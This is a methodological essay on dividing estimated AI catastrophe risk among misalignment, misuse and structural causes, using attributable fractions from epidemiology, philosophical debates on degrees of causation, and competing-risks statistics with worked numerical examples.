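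Means are easier to interpret. If every person's shares add up to 100, so do the means, and the mean for a group of scenarios is the sum of their separate means. Adding the published means gives misalignment between 45 and 54 per cent. (The six published means seem to total slightly more than 100, perhaps because of rounding or because some respondents' answers didn't add up to exactly 100.) One extreme answer has little effect with 75 respondents, since a person who goes from 10 to 100 per cent moves the mean by only 1.2 points. Means are probably the better choice for dividing risk among several causes, ideally shown with the spread of individual answers. But they can't correct an error that most respondents share, so if the list pulled everyone towards equal shares, it pulled the mean there too.

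A mean of shares also weights everyone equally, including people who think a catastrophe is very unlikely. The alternative is to average each person's whole distribution, including the probability of no catastrophe, and then calculate the shares. Suppose one forecaster puts the total risk at 50 per cent and attributes 80 per cent of it to misalignment, while another puts it at 2 per cent and attributes 20 per cent of it to misalignment. The mean of their shares is 50 per cent. Averaging the whole distributions gives a total risk of 26 per cent, of which 20.2 percentage points come from misalignment, so misalignment's share is 78 per cent.

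The second method is better for estimating what the group should expect if a catastrophe happens, since a catastrophe would be evidence that the pessimist was right. But it largely reproduces the pessimists' shares. In the example, the first forecaster supplies 25 of the 26 points. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents' total risk estimates in the 2020 survey ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent, so the most worried respondent would count a thousand times as much as the least worried.

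## When causes interact, shares need not add up to 100 per cent

Even a single forecaster with a clear question and carefully considered probabilities may be unable to divide total AI risk among its causes, because the causes often act together. This leads to an argument that such divisions make no sense at all:

1. A cause's share should be the part of the risk that the cause is responsible for.
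2. A cause is responsible for whatever risk would disappear without it.
3. Some catastrophes need two causes, so removing either one would prevent them.
4. Each of these catastrophes counts in full towards both causes. The shares therefore add up to more than 100 per cent, and they can't be parts of a whole.

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because many diseases also have several causes. Their work supports some steps of the argument and undermines others.

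### Calculating attributable fractions

The second step makes a cause's share the same as its attributable fraction. If R is the total risk, then

AF = (R − R without the cause) / R.

In the invented example, 20 of the 100 futures end in catastrophe, so the total risk is 20 per cent. Two of these catastrophes need only misalignment, and six need both misalignment and a race between developers. Without misalignment, none of these eight would happen, so the risk would fall to 12 per cent. Misalignment's attributable fraction is therefore (20 − 12) / 20, or 40 per cent.

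| Cause removed | Catastrophes averted | Attributable fraction (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 2 + 6 = 8 | 40 |
| Misuse | 3 + 5 = 8 | 40 |
| Structural causes | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 | 75 |
| **Sum** | 31 | 155 |

The middle column adds up to 31, although there are only 20 catastrophes, because 11 of them need a race as well as misalignment or misuse and so are counted twice. Each of the three fractions is still correct, but their sum is not meaningful.

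Anyone who wants to know what removing two causes would achieve has to count the futures again. Removing both misalignment and structural causes would avert 17 catastrophes, or 85 per cent, whereas adding their separate fractions gives 115 per cent. The totals differ because, once the structural causes are gone, removing misalignment averts only two more catastrophes instead of eight. For misalignment and misuse, adding the fractions does give the right answer, 80 per cent, because the two never occur together in the example.

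The fractions also depend on how broadly each cause is defined. "Structural causes" includes every harmful social condition in the example. If the wars in its last row are unrelated to the race between developers, removing only that race would avert 11 catastrophes, or 55 per cent. Structural causes have a larger fraction than misalignment partly because the term is so broad.

### Smoking, asbestos and Rothman's model

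The standard example of a sum above 100 per cent is lung cancer among people who both smoke and work with asbestos. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, use illustrative figures for 1,000 such people, of whom 35 develop the disease. One would have developed it anyway, nine developed it because of smoking alone, four because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because of the two together.

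Without smoking, 9 + 21 = 30 of the 35 would have escaped the disease, which is 86 per cent. Without asbestos, 4 + 21 = 25 would have escaped, which is 71 per cent. The fractions add up to 157 per cent, although removing both exposures would prevent only 34 cases, or 97 per cent. (Pearce and Greenland's manuscript has 61 per cent for asbestos and 147 per cent for the sum. This looks like a slip in the arithmetic, because 25 divided by 35 is 0.71.)

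This calculation is based on a model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes a sufficient cause as a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the disease, but would not be enough if any one were missing. Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and a person falls ill when the first of them is complete. Epidemiologists often draw each sufficient cause as a pie and its conditions as the slices.

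Each row of the example with 100 futures corresponds to a kind of pie. Misalignment is a slice in two of these kinds, and structural causes are a slice in three. Even the pie for "misalignment only" has other slices, such as an AI system capable enough to do enormous damage, but these are taken as given in the example. The attributable fraction of highly capable AI, calculated in the same way, would be close to 100 per cent.

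In this model, the slices can arrive at different times. Pearce and Greenland point out that a person might smoke at 18 to 20, work with asbestos at 45 to 65, and develop a cancer that would not have occurred without both. Similarly, a race between developers could lead one of them to release a system in a hurry, and the race could end years before that system causes a catastrophe. The catastrophe would still have depended on the race.

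### When either cause would have been enough

The argument so far omits cases of redundancy, in which two causes are both present and either alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. These cases can push the sum of the shares down, whereas catastrophes that need two causes push it up.

In a different hypothetical set of 20 catastrophes, five come from misalignment only and five from misuse only. In each of the other ten, a misaligned system and a terrorist group are both about to cause the catastrophe, and either would succeed without the other. Removing misalignment averts only the first five, because the terrorists would still cause the last ten. Misalignment's attributable fraction is therefore 25 per cent, and so is misuse's. The two fractions add up to 50 per cent, even though removing both causes would avert all 20 catastrophes.

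With two causes, and with every catastrophe due to at least one of them, the general rule is

sum of the fractions = 1 + (I − D) / T,

where I is the number of catastrophes that need both causes, D is the number for which either would have been enough, and T is the total. The sum is above 100 per cent if interaction is more common than redundancy, and below it if redundancy is more common. The fourth step of the argument therefore follows only if there are more catastrophes of the first kind than of the second.

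A sum of exactly 100 per cent doesn't show that the causes act separately, because interaction and redundancy may cancel out. Pearce and Greenland illustrate this with two people, both exposed to two causes of a disease. One would fall ill from either cause, and the other only from both together. Removing either cause would save only the second person, so each cause's fraction is 50 per cent. The fractions would be the same if the causes acted separately, with one person sensitive only to the first cause and the other only to the second. Likewise, if a forecaster's fractions for misalignment and misuse add up to 100 per cent, the two causes may or may not interact.

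Redundancy becomes more common as the causes become more common. In one of Gatto and Campbell's examples, people already exposed to one cause complete two different pies if they also acquire three other conditions. If 40 per cent of people have each condition, independently of the others, then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, complete both pies. When the two pies share a slice, people need only two more conditions, and the figure rises to 16 per cent. Misalignment and misuse catastrophes probably share slices, such as very capable AI and weak security at the companies that build it, so a future with one of these dangers is more likely to have the other.

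People who think catastrophe is very likely can give a small attributable fraction to a cause they consider very dangerous. Suppose misalignment and misuse are independent and each would cause a catastrophe in 10 per cent of futures. The total risk is 19 per cent, and without misalignment it would be 10 per cent, so misalignment's attributable fraction is 9/19, or 47 per cent. Now suppose each would cause a catastrophe in 90 per cent of futures. The total risk is 99 per cent, and without misalignment it would be 90 per cent, so the fraction is only 9 per cent, even though misalignment is nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe. In both cases, removing misalignment lowers the total risk by nine percentage points. A small attributable fraction can therefore mean either that a cause is unimportant or that it is one of several causes that are each nearly certain to produce a catastrophe.

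### Does responsibility mean what would be avoided?

The redundant cases also cast doubt on the second step, which equates responsibility with the risk that would disappear. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a soldier at the Somme who is killed by a machine gun ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun killed him, but if it had missed, the shell might have killed him almost at once, so removing machine guns might not have saved his life.

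Greenland and Robins distinguish cases in which a cause played a part from cases that would not have happened without it. An attributable fraction counts only the second group, which can be much smaller. In one of their examples, 24 people develop leukaemia within 20 years of a nuclear weapons test, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6 / 24, or 25 per cent. The radiation may have caused six cancers and had no effect on the other 18, or it may have made every case happen five years earlier, in which case it harmed all 24 people. The count of cases is the same either way, so telling the two apart would take knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia rather than a larger study.

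Votes and other group decisions can produce an even larger gap. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) describes a cabinet whose members all vote to start an unjust war. The motion would have passed without any one of them, so each vote has an attributable fraction of zero, and the fractions add up to zero. It would be strange to conclude that nobody in the cabinet was responsible. Similarly, if ten companies are racing and any of them would release the same dangerous system, closing one averts nothing, although ending the race might avert the whole catastrophe.

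For a court or a historian, then, the second step is often false. It is much more reasonable for someone deciding what to prevent. Greenland and Robins say that no single measure is always best, but that the number of cases that would not have happened without the cause is the relevant one when all that matters is whether an outcome occurs by a certain time. Total AI risk is the probability of a catastrophe by a stated date, so this measure suits it, at least for people who don't care how long before that date the catastrophe happens.

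Even then, a cause's attributable fraction depends on its surroundings. Greenland and Robins give the example of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough phenylalanine. Where people eat very little of it, the gene's attributable fraction approaches zero, though the gene is unchanged. A forecaster who expects a treaty to end the race between developers should likewise expect fewer catastrophes from misalignment, even if AI systems are just as likely to have the wrong goals.

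The law still has to divide responsibility for joint cases. If a smoker's lung cancer would not have occurred without both smoking and asbestos, it is wholly attributable to each exposure, and two full payments would compensate the patient twice. Greenland and Robins suggest that the two responsible parties could split the loss, but they consider choosing the proportions a legal problem, not a scientific one. When they wrote, American courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay for everything. A forecaster could divide the 11 joint catastrophes in the example by a similar convention, such as the Shapley value, which averages a cause's contribution over all the orders in which the causes could be removed. The shares would then add up to 100 per cent, but no fact about the catastrophes would make that convention the correct one.

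### Causes of ill health that seem to add up

Public health researchers have often published shares that add up to about 100 per cent anyway. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) criticises several prominent examples. In the best known, a table prepared for the US government in 1981, the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto attributed 35 per cent of cancer deaths to diet, 30 per cent to tobacco and smaller amounts to other causes, for a total of about 97 per cent.

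Doll and Peto knew that the percentages could overlap and warned readers not to add them up. According to Krieger, researchers and journalists have treated them as parts of 100 per cent ever since. Peto's revised table, published in 1985, had almost the same percentages but included a new line giving the total as "200 or more". A note explained that one cancer may have two or more causes, and that the listed figures added up to about 100 only by coincidence.

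This history is a warning for anyone who publishes attributable fractions for AI risk. If the fractions for misalignment, misuse and structural causes happened to add up to 100 per cent, say 45, 25 and 30, most readers would take them for shares of a single whole, even if the text explained that they overlap. The overlap is at least obvious when the total is 155 per cent.

Krieger also gives the example of phenylketonuria, whose severe effects are 100 per cent genetic and 100 per cent environmental, since both the gene and the diet are necessary. Krieger thinks people keep dividing the causes of health into parts because they still imagine nature and nurture as separate, competing forces. The labels "technical" and "structural" could lead people to think of AI risk in a similar way.

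But Krieger goes too far in claiming that the fractions for several causes must add up to more than 100 per cent. They do when the causes interact and there is no redundancy. With enough redundancy the sum falls below 100 per cent, as in the example of the misaligned system and the terrorists.

Krieger also criticises studies that measure a cause by how well it explains the differences between people. An example from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose shows what can go wrong. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, smoking could not explain why some people got lung cancer and others didn't. Researchers would trace the difference to genes and conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, even though most cases would disappear if people stopped smoking.

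Forecasters could make the same mistake with competition between AI developers. Someone who expects a race in every future might attribute nearly all the risk to misalignment, because the disastrous futures differ from the safe ones mainly in whether the AI systems have the wrong goals. They could do so even if ending the race would avert most of the risk. An attributable fraction avoids this error because it compares each future with what would have happened without the cause, rather than with other futures.

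### Whether one cause can contribute more than another

Philosophers have asked more generally when we can say how much of an effect was due to each cause. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 1994, first published in 1988) gives a clear case where we can, in which gravity and an electrical force both accelerate a particle. The particle's actual acceleration is the sum of the accelerations each force would produce alone, so we can find each force's contribution by asking what would have happened with only that force.

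Lewontin (2006), a reprint of the geneticist's 1974 paper *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man only makes the mortar and the other only lays bricks, measuring how much mortar and how many bricks went into the wall tells us nothing about who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, we cannot say how much of the event was due to each.

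Lewontin distinguishes this problem from telling alternative causes apart, such as working out which of two genetic conditions a patient has. In the example, anyone who knew the facts could tell the two catastrophes that need only misalignment from the three that need only misuse. The 11 joint catastrophes need both causes, so they can't be divided into shares, just as the wall can't be divided between the bricklayer and the mixer.

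Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the idea that one cause can contribute more than another. If Suzy picks 600 of 1,000 apples and Billy picks the other 400, it seems natural to say that Suzy contributed more, because a larger portion of the outcome depended on her. This works because the outcome can be divided into individual apples. Demirtas acknowledges in a note that the idea may be difficult to apply to several people who kill someone together, but expects that a more sophisticated account of portions could help. An AI catastrophe that needs both misalignment and a race is more like the killing. We can divide the total risk among separate possible catastrophes, but we can't divide a jointly caused catastrophe any further.

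Beebee and Kaiserman offer a measure that does divide a single event. They define a cause's contribution by how close it came to being enough without the other causes. For two causes X and Z that together produced an event Y, the contribution of X is

P(Y given X) / (P(Y given X) + P(Y given Z)).

Their example is a car crash caused by a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together. The driver was so drunk that almost any distraction could have made him lose control, but the rain would have been no danger to a sober driver. If a crash had a probability of 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, then drunkenness contributed 0.9 / 1.1, or 82 per cent, and the rain 18 per cent. The contributions always add up to 100 per cent because the formula divides each probability by their sum. But they don't show what would happen if one cause were removed. Removing the drunkenness would have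 averted the whole crash, not 82 per cent of it. Without the rain, something else would very likely have made the drunk driver crash.

Applied to AI, the measure can give more credit to the rarer cause. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when there is both a misaligned system and a race, and that the two are independent. The probability of catastrophe given misalignment is then the probability of a race, and the probability of catastrophe given a race is the probability of misalignment. If a race has a 90 per cent chance and misalignment a 10 per cent chance, the measure assigns 90 per cent to misalignment and only 10 per cent to the race. Yet removing either would avert every one of these catastrophes, so both have an attributable fraction of 100 per cent.

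People also seem to judge causes this way. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, review experiments in which a player wins a prize only by both rolling a six and tossing heads. People judge that the six, the less likely event, did more to cause the win. When either event would have been enough, they tend to give more weight to the more likely one. This may be another reason for forecasters who take a race for granted to call a joint catastrophe "mostly misalignment".

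In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that causes of a particular event contribute to different degrees, so Beebee has co-written papers on both sides. They point out that the proposed measures rank the same causes differently. In a forest fire started by lightning, the oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, since a careless smoker might have started the fire instead. But the lightning came much closer to being enough on its own, because forests always contain oxygen and rarely burn.

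The title refers to the same problem in their own work. They imagine that one author had the idea without which the paper might not exist, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. Each fact matters for some purpose, such as deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions. They argue that nothing is gained by calling one of these facts the degree of causation, when we can directly ask, for example, who wrote the most words.

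Baron and colleagues argue that combining the measures into one overall ranking doesn't help either. They cite a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. For instance, no single ranking should always decide the result, and the order of two options should depend only on how the separate rankings order those two. This part of their case seems weaker, because the theorem is about rankings, and someone with numerical measures could take a weighted average of them. But that person would still have to justify the weights, which again raises the question of what the shares are for.

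Illari and colleagues reply that degrees of causation can be useful without being unique. A well-known map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. Nobody can act on such a map without some idea of which factors matter most. Scientists disagree about how to measure a poor diet but agree that it causes disease. Illari and colleagues accept that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

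Their dispute with Baron and colleagues is largely about cases like one from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, who denies that causation comes in degrees. Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one version either bullet alone would have killed the victim, and in the other it took both. Each assassin contributed more in the first version if contribution means being close to sufficient for the death, but more in the second if it means being necessary for it. The first version is a case of redundancy, where attributable fractions add up to less than 100 per cent, and the second is a case of interaction, where they add up to more.

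Both sides may be right about AI risk. Baron and colleagues object only to degrees of causation for particular events. They find it plausible that, across a whole population, smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity. Total AI risk covers many possible futures, so it is more like a population than a single death. We can compare how much of that risk misalignment and misuse account for, as Illari and colleagues would want. But we have to say which measure we are using, because different measures give different results for populations too.

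### What a sorting rule can still do

The argument against dividing AI risk starts from the premise that a share must express responsibility, so it fails if that premise is false. An assigned share is only the portion of the total risk that a sorting rule puts into a category. Assigned shares always add up to 100 per cent, however much the causes interact, because the rule counts each catastrophe once.

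The shares still depend on how the rule classifies joint catastrophes. For the example, the table compares the attributable fractions with the shares under two rules, all in per cent. The "structural last" rule counts joint catastrophes under misalignment or misuse, and the "structural first" rule counts them under structural causes.

| Measure | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural causes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
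| Assigned share, structural last | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Assigned share, structural first | 10 | 15 | 75 | 100 |
| Attributable fraction | 40 | 40 | 75 | 155 |

Both sets of assigned shares are valid divisions of the same 20 catastrophes, and each share is also a probability. For instance, under the rule that puts structural causes last, there is a 40 per cent chance that a catastrophe, if one happens, will involve misalignment. That could help someone decide what kind of disaster to prepare for.

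A reader who used the same shares to guide prevention could be badly misled. From the 20 per cent share for structural causes, the reader would expect removing them to avert four catastrophes, when it would avert 15. Under the other rule, misalignment's share is 10 per cent, so the reader would expect removing it to avert two catastrophes, when it would avert eight.

When either of two causes would have been enough, a cause's assigned share can instead overstate how much removing it would help. In the earlier example, either misalignment or misuse would have been enough in ten of the 20 catastrophes. A rule that assigns all ten to misalignment gives it a share of 75 per cent, but removing misalignment would avert only 25 per cent of the catastrophes, because misuse would still cause those ten. The assigned shares would match the attributable fractions under every reasonable rule only if each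 catastrophe had just one of the three causes.

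## When one catastrophe would come before another

Human extinction can happen only once. If terrorists use AI to kill everyone in 2050, a misaligned system cannot do so in 2060, even if it otherwise would have. Anyone who sorts catastrophes by cause will count the extinction as misuse. Statisticians call such dangers competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents anyone from observing the others. This is a form of redundancy in which the causes would act at different times, so a cause's share of the risk depends partly on what else might happen first.

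Catastrophes that fall short of extinction can happen more than once. A world that had lost a tenth of its people to misuse could still suffer a misalignment catastrophe later. A forecaster can make the shares add up to 100 per cent by counting only the first catastrophe.

### Hazards and first strikes

A cause's hazard is the yearly rate at which it produces a catastrophe, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. Suppose two causes act independently and have constant hazards h₁ and h₂. Over t years,

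P(any catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t)

P(cause 1 strikes first) = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂) × P(any catastrophe)

P(cause 1 strikes, if it is the only cause) = 1 − e^(−h₁t).

A sorting rule assigns a cause the probability that it strikes first. The only-cause probability describes a hypothetical world in which nothing else can go wrong. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions*, a medical statistics paper, warns that this interpretation requires the causes to be independent.

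A factor can change the probability that an event happens first without changing its hazard, the rate at which it occurs among those still at risk. *Estimating risk of encapsulating peritoneal sclerosis accounting for the competing risk* gives an example from dialysis, a rare complication in which scar tissue encases the bowel. A patient's age did not seem to affect the rate at which the complication occurred, but it did help to predict who would get it once the researchers allowed for deaths. Presumably many older patients died of something else first. Earlier studies ignored those deaths and so overestimated the risk. Such overestimates grow with the length of the study and the risk of death from other causes.

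### Why the total matters

The table gives the formulas' results, in per cent, for a 50-year period in which misalignment is always twice as hazardous as misuse.

| | Misuse 1% a year, misalignment 2% | Misuse 0.04% a year, misalignment 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 77.7 | 5.82 |
| Misuse strikes first | 25.9 | 1.94 |
| Misuse, if it were the only cause | 39.3 | 1.98 |
| Total risk without misuse | 63.2 | 3.92 |
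| **Reduction from removing misuse** | **14.5** | **1.90** |

With the higher hazards, misuse gets credit for 25.9 percentage points of risk, but removing it lowers the total by only 14.5. The other 11.4 points are futures in which misuse strikes first and misalignment would have struck later in the same 50 years. Removing misuse only postpones catastrophe in those futures. (The postponement may still be worth a lot. The average wait for a catastrophe rises from 33 years to 50.)

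With the lower hazards, the risk credited to a cause almost equals the reduction from removing it, because two catastrophes would rarely have happened in the same 50 years. The difference therefore matters most to people who think catastrophe is likely. At a total risk of 20 per cent, with the same ratio of hazards, misuse is credited with 6.7 percentage points, and removing it would lower the total by 6.2. At 99.9 per cent, the total that Roman Yampolskiy gives, misuse would be credited with 33.3 points, but removing it would lower the total by only 0.9.

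High totals also change how the causes compare. In the high-hazard case, misalignment gets exactly twice as much credit as misuse, but removing misalignment lowers the total by 38.3 points, more than two and a half times as much as removing misuse does.

To survive several independent risks, humanity must survive every one of them, so the survival probabilities multiply. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two threats that humanity has a 4 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 to 9 increases the chance of surviving both more than raising the 40 to 80 does, since 9 per cent of 40 per cent is 3.6 per cent and 4 per cent of 80 per cent is only 3.2. Most people probably won't account for this intuitively. In their experiments, with 2,072 participants in total, people who divided a budget among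 several such threats put too little into the ones that humanity was least likely to survive.

### What records of first strikes cannot show

All these calculations assume that the causes are independent. Tsiatis proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975) that even perfect data on which cause came first, and when, cannot show whether this assumption is true.

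For any set of records, the proof constructs a model in which the causes are independent. Each cause's hazard at a given moment is the rate at which it is striking divided by the fraction of cases that have survived so far. Independent causes with these hazards would produce exactly the same records. A good fit between an independent model and the data is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent, although Tsiatis complained that researchers often expressed satisfaction when they found one.

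The error from assuming independence can be large. Tsiatis imagined two diseases, where animals that would survive one for a long time tend to die early of the other. With one set of values, an animal exposed only to the first disease has a 37 per cent chance of living to age 10 (in arbitrary units). Someone who had perfect records of animals exposed to both diseases, but assumed independence, would calculate 14 per cent.

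The same difficulty would arise if we could watch 1,000 copies of Earth for 50 years. Suppose that, as in the high-hazard case, misuse strikes first on 259 of them, misalignment strikes first on 518, and 223 survive. We couldn't observe whether misalignment would have destroyed the 259 later in the 50 years if misuse hadn't. Removing misuse could save anywhere from none of them, if misalignment would have destroyed them all, to all 259, if it would have destroyed none. Independence implies that it saves 145, but the records fit any number in that range.

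Statisticians can narrow such ranges only by adding assumptions. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026), in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks*, describe the ranges without these assumptions as wide and uninformative, and say that data cannot test the assumptions. Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, shows that data can test some combinations of them. For instance, a researcher might assume a particular form of dependence between the risks, and that one characteristic of the subjects affects only the first risk while another affects only the second. Data can contradict that combination, but cannot show which assumption is wrong. The test needs many observed cases from groups that differ in both characteristics.

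Forecasters have only one Earth to observe, and no AI catastrophe has happened on it, so they can't measure whether the possible causes are related. Any reasons they have to expect a relationship come from their picture of how the world works. To calculate how much removing one cause would reduce the total risk, a forecaster has to assume whether and how the causes are related, and readers can't check the result unless the forecaster states that assumption.

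### Causes that rise and fall together

Independence is a poor default for misalignment and misuse because a race between developers could raise both hazards at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a race, that during a race the hazard is 2 per cent a year from misuse and 4 per cent from misalignment, and that there is no risk without one. The total risk over 50 years is 47.5 per cent, and misuse accounts for a third of that, or 15.8 points. Removing misuse averts only 4.3 points, because the catastrophes it would have caused are in futures where misalignment is also very dangerous. A forecaster who started from the same total and shares but assumed independence would expect removing misuse to avert 12.6 points.

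In this example, the two causes are dependent only because we don't know whether there is a race. Uncertainty about how capable AI will become has the same effect, since very capable systems would probably make both misuse and misalignment more dangerous. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress increases risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

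In an online discussion of *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, a reader objected to the assumption of independence because some uncertainties affect many risks, such as whether humanity could recover after civilisation collapsed. The author replied that our uncertainty about doom from AI is probably unrelated to our uncertainty about doom from pandemics. This is a reasonable simplification for natural pandemics, but much harder to defend when someone might use AI to cause the pandemic.

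A smaller disaster can also reduce the risk of a later catastrophe, if it leads people to take precautions. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe killed 10 per cent of people. Suppose misalignment has a hazard of 2 per cent a year, and a minor misuse disaster in year 10 frightens governments into adopting rules that halve it. The 50-year risk from misalignment is then 45 per cent instead of 63, if no other catastrophe happens first.

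This complicates attributable fractions. If removing misuse also removes the minor disaster, the forecaster has to decide whether the rules adopted in response to it stay. Without those rules, misalignment becomes more dangerous, so removing misuse reduces total risk by less than it seemed to and could even increase it. This doesn't justify allowing disasters, because governments could adopt the same rules without one.

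Not every disaster makes people more careful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a war between great powers could increase AI risk by making cooperation harder and technological competition fiercer. A terrorist attack that two countries blamed on each other might have the same effect.

### How the end date changes the shares

With constant hazards, the forecast's end date changes the total risk but not the shares. In both cases in the table above, misuse accounts for a third of the risk whether the forecast covers 5 years or 500. The shares do depend on the end date if one hazard starts later than the other. Suppose misuse has a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year from now on, while misalignment has none for 10 years and then 0.3 per cent a year.

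| Length of forecast | Total risk (per cent) | Misalignment's share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20 years | 4.9 | 60 |
| 50 years | 15.6 | 70 |

Three people with the same forecast for every year could publish these three shares and appear to disagree completely. A low total risk doesn't prevent this, because the shares change even when one catastrophe rarely pre-empts another.

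Real forecasts show the same effect for AI's share of all catastrophic risk. Hadshar reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of people. Their median for AI was 0.01 per cent by 2030, 0.73 by 2050 and 2.13 by 2100, and their medians for any cause were 0.85, 3.85 and 9.05. Dividing the AI medians by those for any cause gives AI a share of about 1 per cent by 2030, 19 per cent by 2050 and 24 per cent by 2100. The share for nuclear weapons fell from 59 per cent by 2030 to 44 per cent by 2100. The forecasts were made just before ChatGPT's release, when AI catastrophe must have seemed further off.

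AI's share of the risk can also fall as the end date gets later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe under rapid progress were 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. These imply a risk of roughly 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. If the annual risk from other causes stays constant, AI accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total risk by 2050 but two-thirds by 2100. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that these experts expect the danger from AI to be greatest in the next few decades.

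McAleese uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that may explain such a pattern. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk is concentrated around a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey, AI experts put the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent by 2100 and 7 per cent by 2200, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070. Those figures look like a step risk, while the superforecasters' answers, 1 per cent and 3 per cent, look more like a state risk.

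The order in which technologies arrive also affects the shares. McAleese takes Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk from AI this century and puts the combined risk from other dangerous new technologies at about 8 per cent. If superintelligence arrives first and an aligned one ends all other risks, as McAleese expects, the total is 10 per cent and AI accounts for all of it. If the other technologies arrive first, the total is 8 + 0.92 × 10, or 17.2 per cent, and AI's share falls to 53 per cent, even though AI is just as dangerous when it arrives. It is optimistic to expect an aligned superintelligence to end all other risks, since whoever controls it could use it to seize power.

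Misuse might resemble a state risk, since people could misuse each new model for as long as it is available, while misalignment might resemble a step risk. If so, a forecast that ends before superintelligence arrives will attribute most of the risk to misuse, and the later superintelligence arrives, the more time there will be for a misuse catastrophe to happen first.

### The decline of the classic scenario

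About 69 per cent of the researchers in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues had lowered their probability for the classic superintelligence scenario, which involves a single dominant system. Competing risks may help explain this, since Clarke and colleagues suggested that some of the researchers may have come to expect other catastrophes first.

Suppose a researcher once estimated the hazard at 1 per cent a year for that scenario and 1 per cent a year for all other AI catastrophes combined, and has since raised the second estimate to 3 per cent. The scenario's share of the risk falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and its probability of striking first within 50 years falls from 32 to 22 per cent, even though the researcher still puts its hazard at 1 per cent a year.

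For a researcher whose hazards are all a hundredth as large, the share also falls from 50 to 25 per cent, but the scenario's probability of striking first stays at about 0.5 per cent. Other catastrophes almost never come before it, so its share falls only because the total grows. The survey's main question asked for shares of this kind. If respondents also had shares in mind when they reported lowering their probability, many of the 69 per cent may have been just as worried about a single dominant system as before. Clarke and colleagues could have checked this by also asking how likely the scenario would be if no other catastrophe came first.

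## Methods for giving consistent shares

For the shares to add up to 100 per cent, a forecaster has to decide how to count catastrophes that have more than one cause. In the invented example, 11 of the 20 catastrophes are joint (six need misalignment and a race, and five need misuse and a race). Every reasonable method assigns each of the other nine to its single cause, so the methods differ only in how they treat the 11 joint ones.

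### Sorting by trigger or by background condition

A sorting rule can assign each catastrophe to its immediate trigger, the last cause to act before the harm. A forecaster who uses this rule only has to imagine how each catastrophe would end. The joint catastrophes then count as misalignment or misuse, so misalignment and misuse get 40 per cent each and structural causes get 20 per cent, the same shares as under the earlier "structural last" rule.

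The rule can instead assign each catastrophe to the background condition that made it possible. In all 11 joint cases that condition is the race, so the shares are the same as under the "structural first" rule: 10 per cent for misalignment, 15 per cent for misuse and 75 per cent for structural causes.

Death certificates work much like the background rule. Under the World Health Organization's system, a doctor lists the chain of events that led to the death, and official statistics count the death under the disease or injury that started the chain, known as the underlying cause. Someone who breaks a hip in a fall and then dies of pneumonia counts as having died from the fall. The certificate has a separate space for conditions that contributed but were not part of the chain.

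This works for deaths because the system limits how far back the doctor can go. The doctor can record a fall, but not the poverty that kept the patient in a house with a broken staircase. AI forecasters have no agreed place to stop. They might trace a catastrophe back to a race between developers, then to investors who want quick returns, then to a tax system that rewards those investors. Chin, who traces six catastrophic AI risks step by step from hazard to harm, admits that the choice of starting hazard is partly subjective. Chin usually starts with the AI model's capabilities, which developers already test. A forecaster who sorted catastrophes by that starting point would put nearly all of them in the same category.

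Sorting by trigger avoids this problem but ignores everything that happened before the last step. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) gives an example from advertising. Companies often credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer clicked, even though an earlier one may have made the customer more likely to respond. Similarly, a forecaster who sorts by trigger assigns the race no share of 11 catastrophes that would not have happened without it.

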